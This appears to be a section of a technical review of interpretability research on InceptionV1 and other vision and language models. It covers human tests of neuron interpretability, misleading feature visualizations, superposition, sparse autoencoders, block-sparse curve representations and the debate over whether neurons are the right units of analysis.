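All the tests of InceptionV1's neurons so far relied on people who had studied them for months. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested people with no such training. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons in nine models, and about 76,000 of the answers passed all quality checks. For each neuron, a participant saw nine images that excited it strongly and nine that excited it least, either real photographs or feature visualizations. The participant then chose which of two new photographs excited the neuron more, so guessing would be right half the time.

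When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time. Feature visualizations helped less in every model the researchers tested them on. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, even though some had many more weights or were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. GoogLeNet may have had an advantage in the tests with feature visualizations, because researchers had developed the technique mainly on that network.

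The 80 percent figure applies to the easiest version of the task, in which one new photograph was among those in the dataset that activated the neuron most and the other among those that activated it least. For two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on image captions, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme pairs. Scores fell sharply as soon as they took the photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and people shown feature visualizations did little better than guess. Neurons that were easy to understand in the original task were not always easy with these pairs. Similarly, Cammarata found the strong responses of mixed3b 379 far easier to sort than its weak ones.

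The study provides only indirect evidence about the catalogue. It used 84 neurons from GoogLeNet, spread across the network's nine Inception modules, so it included none from conv2d0, conv2d1 or conv2d2. An even draw would take only about 19 neurons from mixed3a and mixed3b together. The participants also did not see any weights. The researchers acknowledged that they had assumed each feature has its own neuron. They took the above-chance scores to suggest that looking at single neurons is not entirely misguided, but the scores did not rule out features spread over several neurons.

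A later control experiment casts doubt on these scores. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-choice task but replaced the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, probably because the least exciting examples let them rule out one of the answers. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the earlier study, 83 percent to 80, but it ranks lower once each model's control score is subtracted. The 2023 result that newer models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet therefore needs the same correction before anyone can rely on the ranking.

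### Feature visualizations that mislead

The weak showing of feature visualizations raises the question of how far one can trust them at all. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that its visualizations changed completely while its treatment of photographs stayed almost the same. Suppose that neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and built a new neuron A. In simplified form,

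A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E = 1, the first term vanishes, and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E = 0, the second term vanishes, and A equals D. The new neuron thus responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer, the share of photographs classified correctly at the first guess fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With another method, they made all 512 neurons in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly identical pictures, with no loss of accuracy.

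These manipulations prove only that a mismatch is possible, because nobody had tampered with the network that the catalogue describes. A further test used unaltered networks. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good visualization of "cat" should activate much the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. In InceptionV1, visualizations made for the last layer activated very different neurons from photographs in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. Those layers include all of early vision, but the test used only visualizations of class neurons in the last layer. An edge or curve detector has far fewer layers before it in which such a mismatch could arise.

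The criticism matters most where a feature visualization helped to decide what a neuron does, especially if the neuron was studied for only a few minutes. It matters less where the catalogue uses visualizations as names, which only have to be recognisable. Geirhos and colleagues still considered visualizations useful, but proved that they are guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a good deal about the network. This fits the catalogue's practice of combining them with other evidence.

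### Directions in place of neurons

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet with human participants would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about 25,000 dollars. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the participants with a program that measures the visual similarity of the images that most excite a neuron. The program's choices agreed moderately well with the human answers for early layers of ResNet-50 and less well for later ones.

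The program can score any direction, not just single neurons. In an early layer with 256 neurons, Klindt and colleagues grouped similar patterns of activity into 256 directions, and these scored higher than the neurons did. They also scored higher on harder versions of the task, and the advantage largely held in recordings from animal brains. This is direct evidence against the neuron as the best unit, but it is limited because the network was a ResNet-50 trained on small images and the program's scores agree only moderately with people's judgments.

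Colin and colleagues returned to human judges but replaced single neurons with directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Participants either clicked where they thought a feature appeared in a new photograph or described it in words, so they could no longer succeed by ruling out a wrong answer. The study covered the final layers of six vision transformers. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but were worst at locating those features. Someone who finds a feature obvious may therefore still misunderstand it, which is a risk for any catalogue made by inspection.

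Tests with human viewers are still needed alongside automatic scores. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe a direction from captions of the image patches that activated it. They then scored the description by whether a language model could use it to predict responses to other patches, and checked this score in a study with human users. The usual quality measures for sparse autoencoders did not correlate with this score or with one another, so a direction that rates well on one of them may still mean little to a person.

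## Superposition and new analyses of the same layers

The Circuits project's opening essay describes a polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It is neuron 55 in mixed4e, a later layer than any in the catalogue. Feature visualization showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues did not think that the three shared some subtle property.

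Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because the network has only one connection between any two neurons. If each neuron has five meanings, that connection combines 25 possible links between meanings, and a researcher cannot consider them one at a time. Suppose an earlier neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, and a later one to dogs and lorries. A positive weight between them may help the network recognise lorries by their fronts, but it also makes cat faces excite the later neuron. A researcher cannot tell from the weight alone which effect matters.

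The essay also gave an example of how such neurons might arise. One neuron in mixed4c detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its receptive field with car windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network already had a pure car detector, Olah and colleagues concluded that it had not simply failed to separate cars from dogs, and they took this as an example of superposition. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them. They hoped that researchers could "unfold" such a network into pure features, or train networks that do not mix features.

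### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how a layer can store more features than it has neurons. The activity of two neurons is a point in a plane, and three features can have directions in that plane 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activity is x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃. To read off one feature, a later layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. For any two of the three directions this gives cos 120° = −0.5, so the reading for feature 1 is

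x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

Each of the other features interferes with the reading by −0.5. A ReLU removes this error completely when only one feature is present, but not when there are more:

| Features present, each with strength 1 | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

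The errors are tolerable if the features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 percent of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. If each is present in half of all inputs, that share rises to 57 percent. The neurons in this example are also polysemantic. The first one has the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others (it can be negative because it has no ReLU of its own).

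Real layers have far more than two dimensions. A space with n dimensions can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed the idea into a theory. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x into fewer neurons and then recover it:

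x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Storing another feature reduces the network's error on that feature but adds interference with the rest. Without the ReLU, the network never does better by storing more features than it has neurons. With the ReLU, whether storing more helps depends on how rare the features are. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five common features and two neurons, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the others. When the features were rare and equally important, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. The switch from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition, or to giving it its own dimension, was abrupt.

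The toy networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as real networks often do. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less certain that the geometric patterns would.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Two neurons could store just two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not interfere because their directions are at right angles. This would not be superposition, since there are no more features than neurons, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. A neuron that seems polysemantic may also respond to a single concept that people have no name for. The spread-out car detector shows that cars share neurons with dogs, but not that the layer has more features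 than neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders on the catalogue's layers

In 2024 Liv Gorton returned to the catalogue's five layers with sparse autoencoders. The SAEs in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* approximate a layer's activity x at one position in the image as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty, roughly λ times the sum of the strengths, which encourages the SAE to use few features at once. The researcher decides how many directions are available. Gorton allowed two per neuron in conv2d0, four in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight in the parts of mixed3a and mixed3b that the SAEs covered.

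Some neurons that were hard to interpret alone contributed to features that were easier to interpret. The SAE split neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the catalogue had left uncategorized, into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Neurons that seem to have a clear meaning can also combine several features. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, and the SAE appeared to separate it into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector at the same angle.

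For mixed3b's curve detectors, Gorton repeated the original experiments' test with drawn curves. Some SAE features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations between those the neurons prefer. The network thus carries information about these orientations even though no single neuron specializes in them.

Neuron 359 in mixed3b, a "double curve" detector, split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the remaining double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher values of λ. The double-curve feature's maximum response fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, because a higher λ more heavily penalizes using two features, a double curve and a correction, to describe one curve. But it also means the list of features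 depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

Gorton called the work a very early report and presented selected examples. These seemed representative but came with no systematic score, so we cannot tell from them how many of the 1,056 neurons would split into cleaner features. The SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b each covered only one branch, which in mixed3b was the 5 by 5 branch. Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay in the branch whose window suited it best, but results from a later SAE trained on all of mixed3b contradicted this. Many features seemed to extend across branches, and even the most concentrated had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the single-branch results are probably more complete for curves than for other families.

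Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to examine whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, which come just after the five layers in the catalogue. The autoencoders kept only the 32 strongest features at each position. Bozoukov found further examples of related features grouped in one branch, such as detectors for animals facing left or right, but did not attempt a full classification.

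### One block for all curve orientations

An SAE can fill the gaps between curve neurons with more directions, but orientation varies continuously, so there is no natural number of directions at which to stop. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore replaced single directions with small groups of directions, or blocks. Many of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the team includes Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the catalogue. Their block-sparse featurizers approximate the activity as

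x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

where each D is a group of directions and each z is a list of coordinates within that group. The length of z shows how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows which variant is present. In the version used for the curves, the featurizer keeps a fixed number of blocks with the longest z and sets the rest to zero. It therefore limits the number of active blocks, while all the directions within an active block are free to vary.

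An SAE limits or penalizes each direction separately, so its best way to represent something that varies continuously can be to use many directions that each cover a small range. Fel and colleagues argue that this is why SAEs find so many curve features, and that the number is an artefact of the method. They tested this on artificial data made by adding circles, spheres and other shapes together. Block-sparse featurizers recovered between 93 and 97 percent of the variance of each shape, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53 percent. Because the data matched the assumptions behind blocks, the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether they hold in InceptionV1.

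In InceptionV1, a single block with 16 available directions responded to drawn curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through a full circle, the block's contribution to the activity traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into Fourier modes, where mode n consists of cos(nθ) and sin(nθ) and θ is the curve's orientation. The first three modes hold 89 percent of the variance and need two dimensions each, so six dimensions are enough for most of the loop.

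| Mode | Repeats every | Share of the block's variance | Share when noise replaces all but mode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 180° | 18.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 120° | 12.0% | 0.04% |

The second mode may explain why some curve neurons also respond to curves facing the opposite way. Suppose that a neuron combines the first two modes and has the response

max(0, cos θ + a cos 2θ)

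If a = 0.5, the response is 1.5 at 0 degrees and zero at 180 degrees. If a = 1.5, it is 2.5 at 0 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees, so the neuron responds weakly to the opposite curve. On this account, the extra response comes from a regular part of how the network represents curves. Some double-curve neurons could also be described this way. Gorton treated neuron 359 as a mixture of two curve features, but two opposite preferred orientations in a neuron could instead come from the second mode.

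The last column of the table comes from a comparison with a random baseline. Any response to a rotating curve can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so their presence alone proves little. Fel and colleagues kept the first mode of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third modes in the real data were 470 and 314 times as large as in this baseline. Neither the noise nor the block can account for these modes, and the network's raw response contains even more of both modes.

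The baseline does not rule out a family of separate neurons, though. If each neuron j responded to curves as max(0, cos(θ − θⱼ)), where θⱼ is its preferred orientation, the first mode would hold about 84 percent of the family's variance and the second about 15 percent. Narrower responses would put more of the variance into the higher modes. The joint activity of such neurons would also trace a closed loop as the curve turned. Ten neurons and one loop can therefore describe the same activity, so the argument for the block depends on whether it gives the simpler description. Fel and colleagues have evidence that blocks do so in DINOv3, a newer vision model, where blocks of two to four directions described the activity in fewer bits than single directions did, at the same accuracy. They did not make this comparison on InceptionV1.

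### The dispute over neurons as units

Fel and colleagues conclude that curve neurons and SAE features both give a fractured view of one continuous structure. If they are right, the catalogue's ten curve detectors are samples from a continuum, and finding the missing orientations one by one cannot complete the list. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun expect other kinds of data to need methods suited to their structure, and they do not offer blocks as a universal replacement. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* also calls methods based on single directions "a useful tool", provided that researchers remember each direction may cover only part of a larger shape.

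In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) had already moved away from analysing single neurons and described superposition as the main obstacle to work on, but still cited the neuron families of the Circuits project as grounds for hope. A large model may have too many features to study individually, but if they form families that vary by orientation, size, hue or something more abstract, researchers could study the families instead. This is close to the idea of a block, in which orientation is a coordinate within one feature. Olah also still thought that many features recur across vision models.

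Replacing neurons with better features does not fully solve the problem of the 25 inseparable connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied connections that arise because features share the same space, not because one feature helps to compute another. They consider these connections a central issue for explaining a whole model, as opposed to its behaviour on one example.

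The most direct recent defences of neurons come from research on language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They found that a circuit of about 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost perfectly and was about as small as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring a layer's output, which mixes the neurons' values together. Measuring the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the network, whereas an SAE only approximates the network's activity and leaves some of it unexplained.

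Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation with a large set of sparse features. They found that some of these features closely match single neurons. In late layers, such features often accounted for around half of all feature activity. These features tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while the others varied more. This variation is a problem for the view that learned features are the network's true units, since a true unit should not depend on the random start.

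Their results also show the limits of neurons. A neuron's strongest responses were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but its weaker responses were more mixed, much as in the human tests on vision models. Transcoders had features for particular word pairs in about 76 percent of the cases tested, while neurons for those pairs appeared in almost none. Features that matched single neurons were also rare in early layers, so the findings give little direct support to a catalogue of early vision. Elhage and colleagues had found the opposite contrast between the two kinds of model, with many clean neurons in InceptionV1's early layers and few in large language models.

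Other researchers have tried to keep neurons in the analysis without requiring each one to have its own meaning. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes features as groups of neurons, and one neuron can belong to several groups. The groups did about as well as SAEs on tests of interpretability and better at steering a model's output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) addresses the other hope from 2020, that training could prevent polysemantic neurons, with a language model in which only the most active neurons can fire. On an automated test of how well descriptions of neurons predict their activity, the model scored 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. Its score was 43 percent higher than that of an ordinary model with similar performance.
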